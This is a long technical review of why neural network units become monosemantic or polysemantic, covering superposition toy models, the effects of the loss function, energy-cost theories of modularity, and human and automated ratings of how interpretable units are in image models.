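| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Sharing gives a lower loss when p is below one half, and its advantage grows quickly as the features become rarer. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage, because a bias would let a network using the first strategy output the missing feature's average instead of 0. That would reduce the first strategy's loss to p(1 − p), and sharing would then give a lower loss only when p is below one third.

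Sharing a unit gives a lower loss than dropping a feature only because of the ReLU. Without it, an input with only the first feature active would produce (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), and the loss from sharing would be 2p, twice the loss from dropping a feature. Even the best linear readout of the shared unit would miss half of each feature's variance, so its total loss would equal that of dropping one feature and outputting its average.

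Elhage and colleagues describe the general case as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. If only feature i is present, at full strength, the error is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where I is a feature's importance and the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the error on feature i itself. The second is the false signal that feature i produces for other features, which depends on the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ between their directions. The overlap is negative if the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and the ReLU then removes the false signal completely. Three features can therefore fit in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, with no error as long as only one is present. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and look the same as no features at all, which is a small case of the superposition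 catastrophe.

Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove the false signals that this overlap causes, but it would also reduce the true ones by 0.31.

A network trained on five features of different importance, with two hidden units, kept only the two most important features when all features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. In experiments with two features and one hidden unit, small changes in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly switch it between having its own dimension, sharing one and being ignored.

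Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe each feature's share of a layer's dimensions as a capacity between 0 and 1. The capacities can add up to at most the number of dimensions. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of one half, and each feature in a pentagon has two fifths. In their simplified model, the most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get nothing. Those in between share dimensions, but only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time.

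*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives this explanation more mathematical support by proving upper and lower bounds on the error of networks like the toy model. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

This is strong evidence that a shortage of dimensions can cause superposition, but weaker evidence about units, because the toy model has no activation function on its hidden layer and its unit axes are therefore arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network that applies a ReLU to each hidden unit. It had to output the absolute value of each feature, which would take two units per feature if none were shared. When features were rare, the network shared units. In some cases, one unit excited an output it shouldn't have, a second unit inhibited that output, and the final ReLU removed what was left.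 So superposition can involve computation as well as storage. Still, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

### Chance collisions

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that scarcity is not the only cause of polysemantic units, because features can also share a unit by chance when there are units to spare. If so, giving a layer one unit per feature would not be enough to prevent polysemantic units. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this chance sharing happens.

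Their network resembles the toy model but has no biases and has at least as many hidden units as features. Training also penalises hidden activity, in proportion to its size. Before training, each feature has small random connections to every unit. While the feature is still underrepresented, a positive weight w from feature i to a unit changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) w − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first part is larger for larger weights, but the penalty is the same for all of them. If λ is 0.01 and 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.1, for instance, a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As training continues, the threshold for growth rises until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

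Two features may happen to have their largest starting weight on the same unit. With m units, the probability of this is 1/m for any pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the unit. If the weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference, so training does not separate the features. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, and half of the pairs that share a unit have opposite signs, about n²/(4m) units should end up with two features.

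The experiments matched this prediction. They used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The formula gives 64 shared units for the narrowest network and four for the widest. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 units, or 64 per feature, so preventing accidental sharing by adding units requires far more units than features. The report suggests, but doesn't test, copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, so that each copy might specialise in one feature.

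There are two reasons to doubt that ordinary networks work this way. First, no training example contained two features, so sharing a unit did no harm. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features not occurring together, but thought this assumption fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely do. Second, the shared units are positive for one feature and negative for the other. A ReLU unit can't output negative values, and the InceptionV1 unit fires for both cats and cars.

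An experiment without either of these limitations also produced polysemantic units. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 hidden ReLU units on 16 true-or-false inputs, grouped into eight pairs, to detect whether both inputs in any pair were true. Between two and six inputs were true at a time. Eight units would have been enough, each computing ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) for one pair. Instead, the network used six units for one pair, and one of those six responded to four different pairs. The network could still tell the pairs apart because no two pairs shared too many units.

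Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes that give each pair its own unit. With 16 units and eight pairs, each pair can have its own unit in about 5 × 10⁸ ways, but each pair can have any five units in about 10²⁹ ways. Many of those codes would overlap too much to work, and the number of solutions doesn't determine which one training reaches, so Adler and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Using several units for each pair may also have advantages unrelated to chance.

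Other theoretical work shows that training can separate features that start out mixed. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied data that fall into clusters, with a different part of the input determining the correct answer in each cluster. They proved that, if the starting weights are small enough, almost every unit aligns with a single cluster early in training. At that stage the units barely affect each other, and each one moves towards a direction that correlates with the correct answers. Directions that mix clusters can be unstable balance points, where even a tiny deviation moves the unit towards one cluster.

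The theorem assumes a particular symmetrical arrangement of clusters, but experiments with other arrangements also produced specialised units. In one experiment, a network with 4,096 hidden units learned from 25 clusters without being told which cluster each input belonged to. The weights of 16% of its active ReLU units pointed almost entirely towards one cluster's directions. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions, practically none did.

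But a unit can be specialised in this sense and still fire for other clusters. Only about two thirds of the specialised ReLU units got more than half of their activation energy (mean squared activation, summed over clusters) from their own cluster. With GELU, 78% of active units were specialised, but fewer than half of those met this threshold.

These results make accidental sharing seem less inevitable. In the model that Lecomte and colleagues used, nothing separates two features with opposite signs once they share a unit, but in the clustered data, a unit that mixes clusters can improve by moving towards one of them. Whether a chance mixture lasts seems to depend on whether separating its features would reduce the loss on the task.

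### What the loss function rewards

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that the loss function can favour polysemantic units even without superposition. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q for each token, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token. Their example has a single unit that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token.

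Suppose the unit fires only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty and pays nothing. For the other three features, it can only give each of their tokens a probability of one third, which costs ln 3. The average cost is

¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the unit fires for A or B instead, the model always knows which two tokens are possible but never which of the two is correct, so it pays

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

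The polysemantic unit performs better. This isn't superposition, because the layer's output doesn't let a later layer tell A and B apart.

This happens because a unit lowers the cross-entropy more when it conveys more information, and an on-off unit conveys the most when it is on half the time. With 100 equally likely features instead of four, a unit that fired for one of them would lower the cross-entropy by only 0.06, while a unit that fired for 50 would lower it by 0.69.

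However, the model in this example has too few units. The same calculation for more units, with any combination of them allowed to fire, shows how the preference disappears:

| On-off units | Cost with one feature per unit | Cost of the best mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 2 | ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can distinguish all four features if one fires for A or B and the other for A or C. With three units, a code with one unit each for A, B and C also has zero loss, since D is represented by no unit firing. Cross-entropy then doesn't favor either code. The example shows that cross-entropy favors polysemantic units when units are scarce, not that a network trained on it can't have monosemantic ones.

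Even with one unit, whether mixing features is best depends on how common they are. If A makes up more than 40% of inputs and the other three are equally likely, firing for A alone is best. Allowing the unit to take intermediate values strengthens the case for mixing, because one unit with four levels, one per feature, could bring the loss as close to zero as we like.

Bricken and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that changes of architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. They had also trained models in which only one unit could fire at a time, and found polysemantic units there too. Their conclusion may well hold in practice if text contains so many useful features that no layer we have the compute to train has enough units for them. But it would then depend on the number of features and the compute a wider layer needs, and we can't learn either from the four-feature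 example.

They also point out that squared error need not produce this preference. In the four-feature case, the average error is ½ whether the unit fires for A alone or for either A or B. If it fires for A alone, the best predictions have an error of zero for A and ⅔ for each of the other three features. If it fires for A or B, the error is ½ for every feature.

Shi and colleagues review experiments showing that the choice of loss can matter even when the number of units stays the same. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. It beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more features than it had units. But in 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had accidentally added a mixture of the other features to each target. When they removed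 the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on the corrected task. With squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the other half, so rare features and a shortage of units were not enough to make features share units. When they instead raised each error to the fourth power, which penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, the network handled all 100 features, but imperfectly. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features.

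In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features did share dimensions under squared error, but the model only had to store features and recover them. Whether a shortage of dimensions leads features to share them therefore depends on both the loss and the task.

### Equally good solutions with different units

Some networks can perform equally well with mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic units. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network to recover the features. On average, eight features were present at a time. In the main comparison, the network had 1,024 hidden ReLU units, twice the number of features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if its largest activation for any single feature was more than 99.9% of the sum of its activations for all 512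 features.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached nearly the same squared error but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. With the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the other four had units that came close to the threshold. With low learning rates, many units fired for a large share of the features. A shortage of units can't explain this, since the layer had twice as many as it needed. These units also don't look like the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe, which usually involve only two features.

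Jermyn and colleagues noticed that the monosemantic units had moderately negative biases. This makes sense because the compressed features overlap, so each unit receives weak false signals from many features, and a negative bias filters these out.

They therefore tried starting all the biases around −1. No unit could fire at first, which would have stopped training, so they added a rule that slowly pulled the biases back towards zero until units began to respond. They switched the rule off for the second half of training so it wouldn't affect the final solution. With this method, every learning rate they tried led to a highly monosemantic network, with a slightly lower error than before.

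The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to compute absolute values, and it also needed a high learning rate or a weaker pull on the biases. Networks with more monosemantic units had lower errors on this task.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic units, as many as the network had inputs. Together these units computed a simple linear function that adjusted the confidence of the network's output. A person could understand them as a group but not individually.

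These experiments are good evidence that the course of training can determine how interpretable units are. They don't test Bricken and colleagues' argument, because the experiments used squared error and gave the network enough units. Making the hidden layer wider produced more monosemantic units but required more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce that computation by making the networks sparse, but their simple attempts raised the error substantially.

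## How data and energy cost can give each unit one job

The clean and mixed codes for cats and cars are equally good if training doesn't penalize the network's activity. That changes if activations can't be negative and training penalizes their size. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) took these conditions from neuroscience in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, since a neuron can't fire a negative number of times and each spike uses energy. They wanted to explain why some neurons respond to a single variable, such as an animal's position, while others respond to several (mixed selectivity). In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) then worked out when mixing gives a smaller penalty, for a simple network and any data set.

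In this work, a representation is modular if each unit depends on at most one variable. Several units may share a variable.

### What a mixed unit costs

The simple network is a linear autoencoder, which turns a list of variables s into unit activations z and then recovers the variables exactly:

z = W₁s + b₁, with no entry of z below zero

s = W₂z + b₂

There are more units than variables, so superposition isn't needed. Many networks satisfy these conditions, and the theory asks which of them has the lowest cost:

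cost = average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

The first part is the sum of the squared activations, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the weights count.

The weight cost is lowest when the directions for different variables are at right angles. Rotating the code doesn't change this cost, as with the cat-and-car codes, so the choice between a clean code and a rotated one depends on activity.

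Suppose two variables each average zero and are uncorrelated. A unit that mixes them has activation s₁ + s₂ + b, and its average squared activation is

var(s₁) + var(s₂) + b²

Two separate units, with biases c₁ and c₂, cost

var(s₁) + c₁² + var(s₂) + c₂²

The variances are the same in both cases, so mixing saves energy only if

b² < c₁² + c₂²

Each bias must be just large enough to raise the unit's lowest value to zero. If both variables can be at their lowest at the same time, the mixed unit needs a bias of c₁ + c₂, whose square is always larger than c₁² + c₂². If the two lowest values never occur together, a smaller bias is enough.

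One mixed unit can't replace two clean ones, because the network still has to distinguish the variables. A complete mixed code also needs a unit for s₁ − s₂, and the same comparison applies to it.

### A square and a diamond

Suppose first that the data are four equally common points at (±1, ±1), the corners of a square. Each separate unit needs a bias of 1, so the squared biases add up to 2. The mixed unit needs a bias of 2, because both variables are sometimes −1 together. Its squared bias is 4, which is more than 2, so the units should separate.

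Now suppose the four points are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which form a diamond. The separate biases are still 1 each, but s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1. The mixed unit therefore needs a bias of only 1, which is less than the separate biases' total of 2, so the units should mix.

The last two columns below give the average activity cost of a complete two-unit code. The mixed code is the cat-and-car one, whose units have activities (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, plus biases.

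| Data | Mixed bias, squared | Separate biases, squared and added | Cost of clean code | Cost of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A diamond is a square rotated by 45 degrees, and the mixed code rotates it back into a square. The axes that fit the shape of the data use the least energy.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) summarises the theory as the claim that the best code assigns each neuron to just one variable when activity is nonnegative and energy is used efficiently. The diamond shows that this also depends on the data.

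### Why range matters more than independence

Whittington and colleagues originally proved their result for independent variables. If two variables are independent, every combination of their values can occur, including the one where both are at their lowest. Suppose each variable runs from −a to a with variance σ², and the total variance of the units is fixed at C. The lowest possible activity cost for a given set of weights is then

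(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k on unit j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different variables on each unit. The first part is the same for every code. The second part is the price of mixing, and it is zero only if no unit has weights on two variables.

Dorrell and colleagues showed that independence is more than the theory needs. For two variables centred on zero, the best code is modular if and only if

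(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. (The sign of each variable is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest.) In words, every possible mixed unit must cost more than the separate units that would replace it, after allowing for correlation. If even one mixture is cheaper, the best code contains some mixed units. The balance between activity and weights, λ, makes no difference.

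There is also a way to draw this test. Plot the data and stretch a rubber band around the points. Then draw the curve

yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

where the matrix F has the squares of the variables' lowest values on its diagonal and their covariances, with the sign reversed, everywhere else. The curve is usually an ellipse, and the units should separate if it fits inside the rubber band. For both the square and the diamond, it is a circle of radius 1. The circle fits inside the square but sticks out of the diamond, whose sides come within 0.71 of the centre.

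Whether two variables get separate units depends on whether the extreme values of one can occur with the extreme values of the other, which Dorrell and colleagues call range independence. Correlation squeezes the circle into a tilted ellipse, but if both variables run from −1 to 1, the ellipse stays inside the square between those limits, so data that include all four corners always pass the test. Two variables that agree 98% of the time should therefore still get separate units if all four combinations of 1 and −1 occur. The variables in the diamond are uncorrelated, yet their units should mix.

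Experiments with linear autoencoders trained on many data sets confirmed this. Removing a single critical point was enough to turn a modular code into a mixed one. The inequalities predicted which data sets would lead to mixing, whereas a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

However, the theory requires the network to recover every point exactly, however rare, whereas in practice a network gets a combination right only if it is common or important enough. In another experiment, one corner of a square made up only 1% of the data. The units separated the variables when the penalty for errors was high, but when it was lower, the network got the rare corner wrong and mixed the variables.

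Whether variables get separate units also depends on how the penalty on activity grows with activation. If it grows faster than in proportion, as a squared penalty does, range-independent variables get separate units. If it grows in proportion, as many penalties meant to make activity sparse do, a code that mixes variables within units can have an equally low penalty.

### Cutting corners from the data

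Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on data made from six independent variables. Each unit came to represent a single variable when activations were nonnegative and training penalized both activity and weights. Removing any one of these constraints led to units that mixed variables. The weight penalty is necessary because the network could otherwise shrink its activity towards zero and compensate with very large output weights. Sparsity penalties did not separate the variables.

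In trained networks with five hidden layers of ReLU units, every layer separated the variables when the inputs were weighted sums of them. When the inputs were cubed first, the early layers had mixed units and only the later layers separated the variables. This fits the theory, which applies only where activity is a linear function of the variables, because the early layers first had to undo the cubing.

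Dorrell and colleagues tested whether range also matters in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network with 25 hidden units saw a 9×9 image with a single bright pixel. The image had nine regions, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When all combinations of the two were equally common, some units encoded "what" and others encoded "where". Without the constraints, the units responded to both.

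They then changed the training data in three ways. They removed combinations from one corner of the what–where grid, removed combinations along its diagonals starting from the middle, or duplicated combinations along a diagonal to create a correlation. Removing the corner mixed the units much more than the other changes did, even when the statistical dependence between what and where was the same. Removing only the outermost combination did not produce mixed units, but removing more did.

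Two other experiments produced the same pattern. One used a nonlinear autoencoder with three variables and a middle layer of six units. The other used 12,288 images generated from six known variables, and a network with 12 middle units. Each of those units was limited to ten values but did not have to be nonnegative, and the network's weights were heavily penalised. This second experiment therefore supports the broader idea that the shape of the data matters, but it doesn't test the specific argument about biases.

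The theory also makes predictions about recurrent networks that have to produce two waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, they can't both be at their lowest at once, because cos 2t reaches −1 only when cos t is 0. Corners of their joint range are therefore missing, and the units should mix the two waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, so the two waves should be handled by separate units. Dorrell and colleagues found both results in linear and ReLU networks. Ratios such as 3 to 2 also led to separate units, since not enough of any corner was missing.

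The same idea may explain why two studies of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves, reached conflicting results. In one study, rewards stayed in fixed places and the cells' firing patterns shifted towards them. In the other, periods of random and fixed rewards alternated, and the cells still encoded only position. Reward and position were correlated in both studies, but only the second allowed every combination of the two. In a simulation, a recurrent network kept separate units for position and reward until every room had fixed reward places.

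In another of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third responded to both of the known ones. A unit can therefore look polysemantic because the list of candidate features is incomplete.

### Nonlinear codes and overlapping inputs

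Whittington and colleagues later corrected one of their proofs after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error. The corrected theorem assumes that each activation is a linear function of the variables, and they give a counterexample to show that it fails without this assumption. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let

u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

Four ReLU units hold max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0) and max(−v, 0). None needs a bias, since each is zero whenever its partner is active. Their average activity cost is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same output-weight cost. Every unit depends on both variables.

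Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves in this way also requires an energy of 2/3, so the clean code no longer uses less energy than the mixed one. Once a network can use pairs of ReLU units, the argument about biases doesn't favour either set of axes. The evidence that ReLU networks separate variables therefore comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when it pays to split a single variable into two such units. For a variable that is never negative, one unit is best if

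share of inputs where the variable is 0 > (its mean)² / (mean of its square)

If a feature is either present or absent, and is absent more than half the time, representing it with one unit uses the least energy. Most features that people look for in networks are absent far more often than that, so splitting them across several units would waste energy.

The same paper covers variables that reach the network already mixed. If their input directions overlap, the weight cost favors hidden-layer directions that overlap too. This changes the ellipse in the test, so it may change whether the best code mixes the variables or separates them. The balance λ now matters as well. This case is closer to that of an MLP layer, which reads features from a residual stream where their directions may not be at right angles.

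*Convex Efficient Coding* analyzes when an optimal code determines what single units respond to. If the units' responses are different enough, any rotation would make some activation negative, which the theory doesn't allow. Every optimal code then contains the same units, possibly in a different order. This gives a reason to study single units even though many rotated codes carry the same information. But the general theory assumes more units than data points, which no large language model has. The result can still hold with fewer units if the best solution with no limit on units needs only a few.

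A comparison of activation functions supports the role of nonnegative activity. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is never negative, and others used tanh, which can be negative. For two unrelated tasks, they looked for one set of units whose removal harmed only the first task and another whose removal harmed only the second, and gave higher scores to cleaner separations.

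| How they divided the layer | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Into sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After the best rotation they found | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks separated the tasks to some extent, but not along their unit axes, as we would expect if nonnegative activity aligns features with units. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonnegative activity, though, because tanh also levels off at both ends while softplus keeps rising.

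### Mixing as an aid to readout

In the energy theory, units mix variables because it is cheaper. An older explanation, which Dorrell and colleagues trace to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues in 2013, is that mixing makes a layer more useful to whatever reads it. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a later unit should respond only when they differ. No weighted sum of x and y does this. But if the layer also has a unit that fires only when both are 1, a weighted sum is enough:

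x + y − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

The extra unit has to mix x and y nonlinearly, because the later unit can already compute a sum like x + y without it. The older explanation therefore doesn't account for mixtures that are just rotations, like the cat-and-car code, which the energy theory can explain.

Rigotti and colleagues found nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The neurons' responses were varied enough for a weighted sum of them to pick out almost any grouping of the task's 24 conditions. The responses were less varied when the monkeys made mistakes.

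The flexibility that comes from mixing features may matter most before an animal knows what it has to compute. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes monkeys that learned to predict a reward from a particular combination of colour and shape. The task required nonlinear mixing, but the recorded neurons' activity took up fewer dimensions as the monkeys learned. This may be because many mixtures are useful while the right combination is unknown, and only a few are needed afterwards.

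*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that nonlinear mixing also lets noisy neurons transmit information more accurately, even when no task requires the combination. This goes against the energy theory, but that theory leaves out noise, which Dorrell and colleagues list among the effects still to study. Artificial networks usually have little noise when they run, so this advantage of mixing may matter more for brains.

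### From small networks to large ones

The theory gives a clear reason for features to align with units, and its prediction about missing corners held up well in several kinds of network. But the researchers chose the variables, and the layer had enough units for the few they used. A language model has an unknown number of features and may have too few units to represent each one separately. The theory doesn't address which features would share a unit in that case.

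Ordinary training also matches the theory's conditions only loosely. ReLU keeps activations nonnegative, but GELU and gated units don't. Dorrell and colleagues say weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights, corresponds to the weight cost. But only the activity cost favours some axes over others, and Whittington and colleagues say machine learning uses such a cost less often.

An activity cost may put only weak pressure on a network to separate rare features. Suppose two independent features are each present, with strength 1, on 1% of inputs. Two separate units have a combined average squared activation of 0.02. A single unit that adds the features has an average of 0.0202, because the two arrangements differ only on the one input in 10,000 that contains both features. Rare features are also the ones that networks in the toy experiments most readily put on the same unit.

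## Which units are interpretable in ordinary networks

Researchers have found interpretable units in image classifiers, language models and image–text models, although nobody trained these networks to have them. It is harder to say how common such units are, or which training choices make them more common, because researchers usually compare networks that differ in several ways at once.

### An example from each kind of network

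The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the best-tested units in any image classifier. Olah and colleagues checked that the detectors fire on curves in photographs and on artificially drawn curves. They also rotated images that excite one detector. As an image turns, that detector gradually stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts. A unit that responded to something that merely tends to appear alongside curves probably wouldn't behave this way.

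A unit in an image network can be easy to interpret and still have a surprising role. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, whose units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people all contribute to recognising an ox. All three often appear with oxen in the training photographs, for instance when a farmer ploughs a field. The researchers generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of them.

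The best-known interpretable units in recurrent language models are the sentiment unit reported in 2017 and the units Lakretz and colleagues found that track whether a subject is singular or plural. It is clear what both kinds of unit represent, but only the singular and plural units carried information that wasn't easily available elsewhere in the network.

CLIP is a family of models that learn to match pictures with their captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described a CLIP unit that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". They called such units multimodal. They also examined a unit for Donald Trump by sorting images by how strongly each one activated it. Pictures of Trump activated it most, and pictures of associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The label "things associated with Trump" therefore describes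 more of the unit's range than "Trump", which describes the top of it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an MLP unit in the transformer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to its automatically written description, the unit responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied the unit's activation by numbers between 0 and 2 while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. As with the base64 unit, the unit's effect on the output fits the description of what activates it.

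Researchers wrote about these units because they are striking, so the examples can't tell us what a typical unit is like.

### Human ratings of randomly chosen units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, randomly sampled a total of 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, about 30 people chose which of two new images activated it more, a test that Klindt and colleagues later automated.

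When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Neither more parameters nor more training images made the models easier to interpret, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

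This result is evidence against the hope that scaling alone would make units interpretable, but it isn't strong evidence against superposition. A larger model has more units, so fewer features should have to share them, but it may also represent more features.

The 80% figure also depends on an easy test, in which one of the new images activates the unit about as strongly as any image in the data set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the top. People did much worse, and when their examples were generated images instead of photographs, they did little better than guessing. The units people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one.

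Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a further problem with this test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People should have had to guess, but they could still see the weakly activating examples and rule out whichever new image resembled them.

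| Model | Correct with useful examples | Correct with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 80% | 53.6% | 26–27 points |

ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. Subtracting the baseline may not be a perfect correction, since knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is also knowledge about the unit. But a three-point difference between two architectures can't support a ranking if the test gives one of them a six-point advantage.

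The researchers also chose different layers in different models. In the vision transformers, they took units only from MLP layers. In GoogLeNet they used the last layers of its main blocks, and in the other convolutional networks they used convolutions, normalisation layers and the points where a block's result is added to its input. GoogLeNet's good result might therefore partly reflect the choice of layers.

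### Scores for 835 image models

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with an image-similarity program, as Klindt and colleagues had done. The program's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to predict which units people would find especially easy or hard, and tests with new participants confirmed the predictions.

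They scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about equally well in nearly all models, and most of the difference between models came from the worst units. Some models had a separate cluster of units with scores only slightly above 0.5, so the new images could hardly be matched to the examples. Models therefore seem to differ more in how many unreadable units they have than in how readable their clearest units are.

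Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The more accurate models also tend to be newer and differ from older ones in architecture, size, training data and training recipe, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy makes units harder to interpret. The program also compares new images with the weakly activating examples, so its scores may have the same bias that Colin and colleagues found in the human test.

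Following one network through training avoids most of these problems because the architecture and data stay the same. Zimmermann and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet. Even before training, its units scored well above chance, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while the network's accuracy kept rising.

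Their explanation is that a network first learns simple features that help a little with many classes, such as blue backgrounds for fish, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If that is right, the units need not have become more polysemantic. A unit that responds to one complicated thing could score lower than one that responds to blue because its top images look less alike.

The SemanticLens paper reports an apparently opposite result. It measures a unit's clarity by the average similarity of the images that activate it most strongly, computed with another image model. Of two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the one with more extensive training had clearer units. For example, the less trained network used a unit for mop-like textures to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a unit specifically for the dog.

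The two findings may both be correct. The SemanticLens comparison covers only the last layer before the output, where long training may well make units specialise in single classes, whereas the declining score is an average over the whole network. The two findings also rely on different measures. Settling the matter would require a study that applied both measures to every layer of the same networks.

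### Depth and width

In the human study, depth clearly predicted how interpretable a layer's units were only in the two CLIP models, where later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. This suggests that something about CLIP's training matters, but CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in both its training data and what it learns to predict, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

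With 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues found a more detailed pattern. Scores start high in the earliest layers, dip within the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. The correlation between depth and score was about 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers. However, the researchers had first averaged the layers into 30 groups, which removes most of the variation between individual layers. The correlation therefore describes the average trend and doesn't show that depth predicts a particular layer's score well.

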